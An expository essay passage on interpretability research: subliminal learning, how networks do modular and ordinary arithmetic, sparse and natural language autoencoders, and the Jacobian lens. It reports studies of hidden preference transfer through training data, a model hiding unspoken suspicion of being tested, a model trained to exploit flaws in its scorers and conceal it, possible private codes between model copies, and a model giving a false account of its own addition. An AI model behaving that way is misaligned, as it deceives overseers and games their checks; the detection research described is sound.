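Networks can also predict a patient's sex, age, high blood pressure and smoking from a photograph of the retina, according to research that Gichoya and colleagues cite. Sex has a clearer biological basis than race, so a consistent anatomical difference is more plausible here. But a correct prediction doesn't show whether the network uses one large difference that specialists overlooked or many tiny ones.

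A common way to look for the feature is to generate an image that activates the network's "female" or "male" output as strongly as possible. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) tried this with networks that predict gender from other medical images. The generated images were much more abstract than those for everyday photographs, and nobody could interpret them. They were also more sensitive to the method's settings, so some of their strangeness may have come from the method rather than the network.

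If the networks measured the width of a blood vessel, for example, they would be using a factor that people had not expected. If they combined fifty such measurements, the explanation would have too many parts for people to follow. An uninterpretable image could result from either case, or from the networks using a concept that people lack.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

In adversarial images and X-rays, a network uses a hidden signal to classify its input. Language models can also pick up hidden signals from their training text. Cloud and colleagues reported an example in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their set-up. A language model called the teacher is told to be obsessed with cats, then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model built on the same base trains on these numbers. Although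 the numbers never mention cats, the student sometimes answers "cat" or "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

The shared base may explain this. A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so learning to copy the teacher's numbers can also change what the student writes about animals. A toy model with two weights shows how. Its "number" output is the first weight plus twice the second, and its "cat" output is the first weight. The base model has weights of 1 and 1, and the teacher, which favors cats slightly more, has weights of 1.2 and 1.1.

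| | Weights | Number output | Cat output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 1 and 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Teacher | 1.2 and 1.1 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Student after one step | 1.08 and 1.16 | 3.4 | 1.08 |

The student trains only on the teacher's number output. The student's error is 0.4, so a training step like the one in the lender's example, with slopes of −0.8 and −1.6, changes its weights to 1.08 and 1.16. This raises its cat output from 1 to 1.08, although the training data contained nothing about cats.

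In such a model, a small training step moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it was, whatever the numbers or the task. If the teacher's weights differ from the base by *d*, and the number task multiplies the weights by *x*, then the student's error is *x*·*d*, the sum of the products of their entries. A training step moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of (*x*·*d*)*x*. The overlap between this movement and *d* is the same multiple of (*x*·*d*)², which can't be negative.

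The argument doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire a particular preference. If the cat output were the first weight minus the second, the teacher's would be 0.1, but the student's would fall from 0 to −0.08. The argument also depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. A student that started with weights of 1 and 2 would have a number output of 5, and training it to output 3.4 would lower both weights. With the cat output again equal to the first weight, it would fall from 1 to 0.68. Finally, the argument applies to a teacher whose weights differ slightly from the base model's, whereas in the cat experiment an instruction produced the preference.

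The student's training method may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Researchers have found the effect in open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, and reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains customers' versions of the GPT models, so outsiders can't easily check whether the same explanation applies to them.

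Subliminal learning doesn't obviously involve a missing concept, since everybody understands a fondness for cats. But people can't find that fondness in the numbers, which may carry it only for a model whose weights are arranged like the teacher's. Somebody who knows where the data came from can still easily say that the cause was a model that liked cats. Described that way, the cause is an unexpected factor, and a reader who inspected only the training text would miss it.

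### Whether people could learn the signals

Most of the people in these experiments had little or no practice. Zhou and Firestone found that participants who matched labels to eight pictures of coloured static became more accurate as they went along. They could have improved by ruling out pictures they had already used, rather than by learning, because all eight pictures stayed on the screen and each label came up only once.

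Longer training might achieve more, as it did for pathologists who learned to recognise a feature that a machine had found. In a fair test with adversarial images, researchers would magnify the noise until people could see it, give them thousands of labelled examples and tell them after each guess whether they were right. If people still failed, they might be unable to acquire the concept, or the teaching method might just be poor. The experiments so far show that networks can use signals that untrained people miss, which is a much weaker claim than McGinn's that human minds cannot grasp some concepts.

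People can also understand a signal they can't perceive, just as Nagel's Martian without eyesight could understand lightning. If a network that reads X-rays relies on the machine's settings, a radiologist could learn this from the hospital's records without being able to see it in the image.

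## Networks whose calculations have been worked out

On a few tasks, mostly arithmetic, researchers have recovered the procedure a network uses to get from input to output. These are the best cases for asking whether people can explain a calculation that nobody designed, and in what terms. Nobody has yet described the faint patterns in adversarial images or X-rays well enough to say how networks use them.

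### Addition on a clock

Modular addition starts again from zero at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add this way with 113 in place of 12, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network was a transformer, the type behind current language models, but with only one layer. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it got only those right, but after about 10,000 passes through them it also got nearly all the others right, so it must have learned more than a list of answers.

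The network represents each number as an angle. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 9 is at 270. They add up to 480 degrees, which is a full turn plus 120 degrees, or 4 o'clock. This is correct, since 7 + 9 = 16, which is 4 on a clock.

The network stores each angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. On a clock face, these are how far up and how far to the right of the centre the hour is. For 7 they are −0.866 and −0.5, and for 9 they are 0 and −1. Standard formulas from trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

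cos(210° + 270°) = (−0.866) × 0 − (−0.5) × (−1) = −0.5

sin(210° + 270°) = (−0.5) × 0 + (−0.866) × (−1) = 0.866

These numbers are the position of 4 o'clock. To turn the position into an answer, the network gives each candidate answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *a* and *b* are the numbers to add and *w* is the angle of one step. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns, including zero. On the clock, this means *a* + *b* − *c* must be a multiple of 12, so only the right answer gets the highest score.

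| Candidate *c* | 7 + 9 − *c* | Angle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 390° | 0.87 |
| 4 | 12 | 360° | 1 |
| 5 | 11 | 330° | 0.87 |
| 7 | 9 | 270° | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 180° | −1 |

With 113 positions, a single clock would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from its neighbours, which would score 0.998. The network therefore uses five clocks and adds up their scores. One step is 14/113 of a turn on the first clock and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If all five clocks have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

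A weighted sum of five such cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Few explanations of a neural network have passed tests of faithfulness as strict as those Nanda and colleagues ran. Removing any one of the five clocks from the network's output made it much worse, while removing everything except the clocks made it better. When they replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units with values calculated from simple formulas, the network's error rose by only 3% and its accuracy did not change.

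The account also helped explain how the weights came to have their values, the problem of training-opacity. The clocks had been forming gradually long before the network's seemingly sudden success on new sums, which came when training removed the remaining memorised answers.

### Different procedures for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a similar network can get the same answers in a different way. They trained two networks to do clock arithmetic with 59 positions. One, an ordinary one-layer transformer, used the clock method. In the other, they kept the attention step constant, which a transformer can otherwise use to multiply parts of its input together. This network also arranged the numbers in a circle, but it averaged the two positions instead of adding the angles.

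On a clock of 12, 7 and 9 add up to 4, and the point halfway between them is in the direction of 8 o'clock. 1 and 3 also add up to 4, and their halfway point is in the direction of 2 o'clock. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its halfway point on the line through 2 and 8, so the network can find the answer from the line on which the point falls. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, because their halfway point is always at the centre. This is true of 5 and 11, which add up to 4, and of 6 and 12, which add up to 6. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. It was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% of the time with three.

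Zhong and colleagues tested both formulas on the averaging network, keeping one circle at a time. The averaging formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores, but the clock formula accounted for 75%. A formula can therefore fit most of a network's behaviour even if it describes the wrong procedure.

Whether these count as two procedures depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as versions of a single, more abstract procedure. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) mentions two research teams that studied similar networks, trained on other kinds of algebra, and proposed different accounts of what the networks had learned. The outcome was more encouraging for the paper's own networks, which learned to handle combinations of reflections.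 Their solution suggested two mathematical results that the researchers had not known to look for but then proved without the networks' help.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that modular multiplication seemed harder to explain than addition because researchers had looked for patterns with the numbers in counting order, which suits addition. In that order, networks that had learned multiplication appeared to use every possible frequency instead of a few, which suggested a messier procedure. The patterns are simple when the numbers are in order of powers.

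With 7 in place of 113, the powers of 3 leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and then repeat. Multiplying 6 by 4 means adding their positions in this list, 3 and 4. The sum is 7, which is 1 on a clock with six positions, and the first number in the list is 3. This is correct, since 24 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The network multiplies in the same way, by adding on a clock.

Mathematicians call a number's place in this order its discrete logarithm, an idea they knew long before neural networks. The network's procedure was unexpected, but people already had the concepts to understand it, even though the patterns looked messy.

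### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, but they can still represent numbers in an orderly way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with six to eight billion weights, which added numbers below 100 with 77 to 98% accuracy. All three represent a number by its position on clocks with 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions and along a straight line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

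The clock with ten positions represents the last digit. In 36 + 59, the 6 is at 216 degrees and the 9 is at 324. They add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5.

To test whether the model GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it one addition problem and replaced its representation of a number with the one from a second problem. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the second problem's answer. Copying only the fitted helix, which takes nine numbers, had up to 86% of the effect of copying all 4,096 activations. They also wrote formulas for the inputs to the 4,587 most influential hidden units. When they replaced the real inputs with these formulas, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

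They could not isolate the central step of the calculation, which combines two helices into the helix for the sum. They suspect the models use the same trigonometry as Nanda's network, but accept that this may be only one of several methods at work. Nikankin and colleagues instead attribute arithmetic in language models to a collection of rules of thumb. Given the case of the averaging network, a 75% fit is not enough to settle the question.

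Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built a stand-in for the model from internal features that are easier to interpret, traced how these features affect each other, and tested the results by changing activations in the original model. They found two calculations running in parallel. One estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other works out the exact last digit, which must be 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The model combines these results to get 95.

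When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as taught in schools. But its internal calculation was the same as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do addition separately. Nisbett and Wilson's participants similarly gave plausible reasons that were not the real ones. This is a single example about a short sum, and whether longer written reasoning is reliable is a separate question.

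The true account is no harder to understand than the false one. The method is unfamiliar, but it can be summarized as "about 92 and ends in 5." In this case people already have all the concepts they need, and the difficulty was finding out which ones applied.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model had to supply the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, a task that does not look like arithmetic. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This suggests that the model calculated the year rather than recalling a memorised date.

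### Patterns that a calculation does not use

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, finds the month six months after August. They found that it adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The model also represents the months in a circle, like the hours on a clock, but it does not use this circle to add. The same 28 hidden units do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

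Feucht and colleagues copied activations from "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied activations from month questions into plain sums, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, including answers that were exactly 100 too high. They also used the method to study questions that the model got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October. The model had still reached the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of these tests, so many of its errors must occur when it converts the sum to a month.

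*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes a transformer that is easy to misread in a similar way. It learned to find a chosen digit of a number. The textbook method for the hundreds digit of 4,725 is to divide by 100, drop the fraction to get 47, and take the last digit, 7. The researchers could read quantities like the 47 from the network's activations, which would normally suggest that it used the textbook method. By intervening on the network, they found that the answer came from other information, which stayed mostly separate until a late stage.

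In both cases, the researchers found a pattern that matched a sensible procedure, but the network was doing something else, so a probe would have supported the wrong explanation.

### Counting characters before a line break

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies a task closer to ordinary language. Many documents have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts the next word must also predict where a line will end. People can see when they are running out of room, but Claude 3.5 Haiku receives text as a list of code numbers for words and parts of words. These numbers don't show how many characters each word or part contains.

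In one test, the lines were up to 50 characters wide and the current line had reached 42. The next word, "aluminum" with a full stop, needed ten characters including the space, and the model correctly favoured a line break. To do this, it had to count the characters so far, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it had not yet written.

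The model represents the count as a position along a curve that twists through six dimensions, which capture 95% of the variation between the average activations for different counts. The curve keeps neighbouring counts close together and separates the others. On a straight line, 150 different counts would either be too close together to tell apart or need some very large activations. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

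The model represents line width on a separate curve from the character count. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between words, rotate one curve to line up with the other when the count is slightly below the width. A strong match means that the end of the line is near. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so several heads with different offsets work together. The model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91 out of a possible 1.

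Replacing the count in the six dimensions with a different one changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to find a way to make the model fail. They noticed that some heads involved in counting also respond to "@@", a marker in files that record changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the prediction of a line break, while most of the 180 other pairs of characters they tried had only a moderate effect. Their account therefore does more than fit existing data, because it led them to an error they had not seen before.

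The researchers first used probes to test their own guesses. This went badly because they did not know that the model tracked line width and character count separately, or where to look for each. A probe that assumed a straight line could predict the count very accurately, although the model uses a curve. The researchers made progress only after an automatic method had extracted internal features without anyone specifying what to look for.

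That method left Gurnee and colleagues with many small features, such as one active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65. They call the burden of such fragmented descriptions a "complexity tax". Ten of these features turned out to be points along the same curve, so a person can picture that curve instead of many separate parts.

### Explanations in mathematics and in words

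"The line has eight characters left and the next word needs ten" is a semantic explanation of a line break. It is true of the model, but it does not explain how the model works out that eight characters are left. The model does this by rotating one curve against another in six dimensions, which no everyday phrase describes. Nor do people add 36 and 59 by comparing cosines on five clocks, as a network can. Mathematics describes both procedures precisely, so a network can have an explanation even where it has no semantic one, as in Vlerick and Boudry's example of quantum superposition.

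Mathematical explanations also have drawbacks. A specialist can use the clock formula to predict errors or check a network, but a person who has been refused a loan could do little with such a formula. Even a specialist can't carry out the whole procedure mentally, because Nanda's network in effect evaluates 565 cosines for every sum, five for each of the 113 possible answers. People understand the procedure by working through a small case, such as a clock of 12, and seeing that larger cases follow the same rule.

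That works because arithmetic is regular and researchers know the right answer to every sum and can write down possible procedures in advance. *Represented Is Not Computed* points out that tasks involving language and images can rarely be specified so precisely. No known formula determines whether an email is a scam, and a network that detects scams may have no compact rule. Its procedure could be more like a long list of exceptions, which researchers could write out mathematically but not shorten.

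### Effort and unexplained remainders

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis required much manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. Gurnee and colleagues also say their approach takes a lot of researchers' time, and they expect it to be difficult for concepts more complex than a count. They did not find out how the model estimates the line width from several earlier lines, how it handles uncertainty about its count, or what it does when several next words of different lengths are likely.

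Research in 2026 extended these methods to calendar questions and more advanced algebra, but these are still regular tasks with known answers. Even for arithmetic, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that there is still no unified understanding of how language models do it. The language models in these studies all date from 2024 or earlier. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

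In the broadest of these studies, Lindsey and colleagues applied their method to many kinds of prompt, including poems, medical questions and requests for dangerous information. They estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts, and that even their successful explanations capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

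## Attempts to put a language model's internal states into words

Working out a network's whole calculation takes a lot of work, even for a simple sum. Some researchers therefore try only to describe what a language model represents at one moment, without explaining how it got there. The three main methods they have applied to ordinary text are sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens. Each leaves part of the model's activity undescribed, but that part does not necessarily consist of concepts people lack.

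### Splitting a state into features

Each layer of a language model produces thousands of activations for every word or piece of a word. A state is the list of activations in one layer at one point in a text. States are hard to read because many internal features can share the same units. Researchers try to separate these features with a small network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a long list of directions, which are fixed patterns of activations, and rebuilds a state by adding up a few of them at different strengths. Researchers treat each direction as an internal feature and its strength as a measure of how active that feature is.

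Training adjusts the directions so that the rebuilt states are close to the originals, but it also favours using few features at once, often by adding a penalty for their total strength. Suppose a layer has two units with activations of 1.3 and 1.6, and the autoencoder's list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two, at strengths of 1.3 and 1.6, rebuild the state exactly. The third alone, at a strength of 2, gives (1.2, 1.6), which is off by 0.1 on one unit. If the cost is the squared error plus a tenth of the total strength, then

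- the first two directions cost 0 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.29
- the third direction costs 0.01 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.21

so the autoencoder prefers the third direction and leaves a small remainder. The remainder is the price of a short description, and says nothing about whether people have a concept for it.

In 2024 Anthropic trained an autoencoder with about 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3.0 Sonnet. Ronge and colleagues recount that these included features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code and sycophantic praise. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and in pictures as well as text. Anthropic believed a complete list would be orders of magnitude longer, but did not define precisely what "complete" would mean.

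Researchers can test whether the part of a state that an autoencoder fails to rebuild matters by putting the rebuilt state back into the model and checking whether the model still works. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, did this with small transformers that had learned artificial languages consisting of matched brackets, arithmetic expressions or simple English sentences. More than 99% of the models' original output was valid. With the rebuilt states, the share of valid output depended on technical settings of the autoencoder, such as how it rescaled its inputs. It ranged from 0 to an average of 99.9% for arithmetic expressions, from 0.01% to 92% for English sentences, and from 0 to 50% for brackets. The amount an autoencoder loses can therefore depend more on the autoencoder than on the model.

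### How features get their labels

The features come without names. Naming one means looking at the passages on which it is most active and working out what they have in common. There are millions of features, so researchers leave this to a second language model, which writes a description and then uses it to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, so a description that predicts perfectly scores 1.

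A language model will write a description for any set of passages. Every feature therefore gets a label, so counting unlabelled features would not reveal concepts that people lack. A low score for a description is more informative, but it can also mean that the model described the feature badly or that the feature mixes several familiar concepts.

High scores can also mislead. Ronge and colleagues named their study after a coffee feature that also activates on coffins, apparently a
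match on the first four letters of the two words. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test passages mention coffee, one mentions a coffin, and a feature is fully active on those 101 and inactive on the rest. The label "coffee" would score more than 0.99 but would wrongly explain what the model did with the coffin passage. The error would barely lower the score because the exception is rare.

The score also depends only on when a feature is active, not on how it affects the output. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the OpenAI researchers who developed this kind of scoring acknowledged that it can't distinguish what a component does from what merely accompanies it. Anthropic therefore also tests labels by steering, which means fixing a feature at an unusual strength and seeing how the output changes. When it set a feature for transit infrastructure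 to five times its maximum, Claude's advice on getting to a nearby shop changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

Ronge and colleagues repeated this kind of work with a public model, Llama 3.1. They extracted features and used them to steer the model, but the results were sensitive to the layer, the strength of the change and the context. They also found it difficult to distinguish features with similar themes, so two features can each have a sensible label without anyone being able to say how they differ.

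Features can also fail to activate where their labels suggest they should. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* attributes one form of this, called absorption, to the pressure to use few features. If an autoencoder has one feature for animals and another for dogs, a passage about a dog should activate both, but this pressure favours activating only the second. The feature labelled "animal" then does not activate for dogs, and somebody who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the model did not represent an animal. Barez and colleagues list further problems, including duplicate features, features that never activate and features that change when training starts from different random numbers.

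### Features that track a concept without affecting the output

In the arithmetic language that Menon and colleagues used, an operator comes before the expressions it applies to, so a model must track how many expressions are still to come. They found a feature that was active exactly when one more expression was needed. If the model used this feature, setting it to its maximum should have made the model stop after one more expression. They tried setting it to its maximum, to zero and to the negative of its maximum, but in the examples they give, the model still added exactly the 1, 2, 4 or 8 expressions needed to complete each sequence.

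A feature in the English model was active only on adjectives. Changing it had essentially no effect on the share of adjectives in the model's sentences or on how many sentences were grammatical.

The arithmetic model's expressions are complete, so it must keep count somehow. The count presumably reaches the output by a route that doesn't depend on this one feature. The label "one more expression needed" accurately describes when the feature is active. As with Llama's circle of months, though, it doesn't explain the output.

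Menon and colleagues argue that training should reward features for affecting the output. They tried a version of this in their artificial languages, and it often produced features whose effects people could understand.

### The selection problem

Pierucci and colleagues object that methods that look for familiar concepts, or reward them, will mostly find familiar concepts. This objection applies most clearly to probes.

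Sparse autoencoders avoid part of the problem. Šekrst and Geld explain that training rewards an autoencoder only for rebuilding the model's internal states from a few features, whether or not people can understand those features. If people can still name many of them, that is some evidence about the model. This may not hold for larger models, since a review that Ronge and colleagues cite warns that features could become harder to interpret as models grow.

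The selection comes later, when a language model describes each feature in human words and researchers choose which ones to present. If only 300 of 1,000 features matched a human concept, a researcher who examined the 20 with the highest label scores could well find that all 20 had names, and would probably find the same if 950 matched. A Golden Gate Bridge feature in a list of 34 million shows that some features have names, but not what proportion do. Researchers would learn more by drawing features at random, allowing the answer "none of these descriptions fits", much as the comparison of 162 vision models did, and testing the effects of each feature.

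The design of the autoencoder also affects which concepts it finds. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) compared several designs on the same transformer, which had learned a simple artificial English. Parts of speech formed clusters in the model's states, but in all but one of the designs, some features were active together across different parts of speech.

### Rebuilding a state from a description

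In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that describes a language model's internal states in ordinary English instead of as a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) adapt two copies of a language model. The first, the verbaliser, receives a state in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the state from this text alone.

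If *h* is the original state and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one, the loss is

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare this with the error from always guessing the average state, *h̄*:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor reduces it to 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Perfect reconstruction would score 1.

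The reconstructor learns by the usual small adjustments to its weights. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, as training makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to good reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective does not require the text to be readable or related to the meaning of the state. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the score went up.

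To prevent this, they first trained both copies on text summaries written by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each passage. This alone brought the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. The main training, which penalised the verbaliser for drifting from its initial style, raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same amount.

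The selection problem is therefore stronger here than with sparse autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their request for summaries "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. A verbaliser that starts from Claude's guesses about what models think, and loses reward for departing from that style, is unlikely to produce a new word for an unfamiliar concept and will probably use the nearest familiar word instead.

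### Meaning or wording

A verbaliser and a reconstructor that train together could develop a private code, for example by using the order of the passages to convey information that isn't in their meaning. A person could then read the fluent English and miss that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the descriptions before the reconstructor saw them. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French each caused only a small drop in the fraction explained, and the drop did not grow during training. Most of the information must therefore be in the text's meaning.

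Shortening the text to two or three sentences did much more damage, as did removing contradictions. Both changes take out information, so the damage isn't clear evidence of a code. But the damage from removing contradictions suggests that some statements help the reconstructor even though they don't form a consistent description.

Researchers can also test whether the text is useful to a reconstructor that did not train with the verbaliser. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the two kinds of reconstructor and judges each claim in a description separately. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a finding by Anurin that one open model's reconstructor can use another model's descriptions, though reconstruction worsens by an amount equivalent to about 20 to 60% of the gain from the main training. Much of the text therefore has a meaning that different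 models share. Anurin also found that the descriptions were largely summaries of the input, which would help to rebuild a state without revealing what the model was doing with the input.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions are related to the output. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its state at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They then replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into states, and the researchers added the difference between these states to the model's real state.

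When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, including one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the state with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where earlier research had found the planned rhyme.

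The edit contained the word "mouse", so it may only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would be rewarded. It nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and applied the difference between the two versions, the model gave odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures what the model believes. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may act like a new instruction in the prompt, so the experiment shows that the state influences the choice, not that it is a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

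### Invented details and true descriptions

The descriptions contain many false details. One description, produced for a text about Korean historical records, named a specific source that the text did not mention. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than names and quotations, and statements that recur at several points in a text are more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement usually damages the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to use for checking individual statements. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

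Researchers can check these statements against the text, but they can't check a statement about what the model suspects or intends in the same way. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the state, not that the description is true. At a party, "the doctor by the window" can pick out the right person even if she is a chemist. In the terms used earlier, a description can be plausible, and useful to the reconstructor, without being faithful.

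In many safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6's output did not mention a suspicion of being tested, but descriptions of its internal states sometimes did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such descriptions in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model's output never mentioned the suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4% (2 of 50), and both sessions were about designing evaluations. The rate in tests tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic.

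Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state in a language model distinguishes tests from real use, but it might represent an artificial prompt or the format of a test rather than a belief about being tested. People have words for all these possibilities, so the difficulty is choosing the right description, not lacking a concept.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) shows that better reconstruction doesn't always mean more informative text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. The model nearly always did better with descriptions of its own states than with the original text, so the descriptions can reveal information that the model represents but doesn't report when asked.

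Scores on all the tests improved in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and methods for solving maths problems, while reconstruction continued to improve. Rewarding true statements late in training reduced the number of false ones, but doing so from the start made the text vague.

Even with these faults, descriptions can lead researchers to causes they would not have thought of. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model answered in it, and before anything in the prompt obviously suggested Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

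Free text can also name a familiar concept that a list of features lacks. In one test, researchers trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the programs that score its answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting the scoring. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder mentioned known biases in the scoring programs, though that autoencoder had started from a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of those biases. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, put into words the difference between a model's states before and after it learned to conceal a secret word. The resulting text revealed the word for most of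 the models they tested.

### Words a model is ready to produce

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers, introduced the Jacobian lens. The method measures how a slight change in each activation would affect the model's scores for possible words, both immediately and later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of these rates of change. The method doesn't need a second model to write descriptions.

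The effect of changing an activation depends on the context, so the researchers averaged the slopes over 1,000 prompts. These averages give each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary a direction, and the lens ranks the vocabulary by how well a state matches each direction. Suppose that, on average, raising the first of two activations by 1 raises the score for "spider" by 2, while raising the second by 1 lowers it by 1. A state of (0.9, 0.3) then scores 2 × 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.5 for "spider". The top-ranked words are ones the model is ready to produce if an occasion arises, though it may never produce them.

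For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Similar swaps produced the predicted answer for 70% of 50 such prompts with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and for 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

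The researchers then removed the ten strongest word directions from each state across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently and could judge whether a review was positive, find an answer in a passage and choose between multiple-choice answers. But when the directions were removed from the widest range of layers, its accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step, like the one about the spider, fell almost to zero. It also did worse at analogies, summaries, translations and sonnets, scoring well below an unaltered Haiku 4.5 on such tasks. Its performance on maths problems suffered much less when it could write out its steps.

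These word directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's states, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. Usually only about 25 words are meaningfully active at once. The researchers compare this small part to the fraction of brain activity that people can report, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

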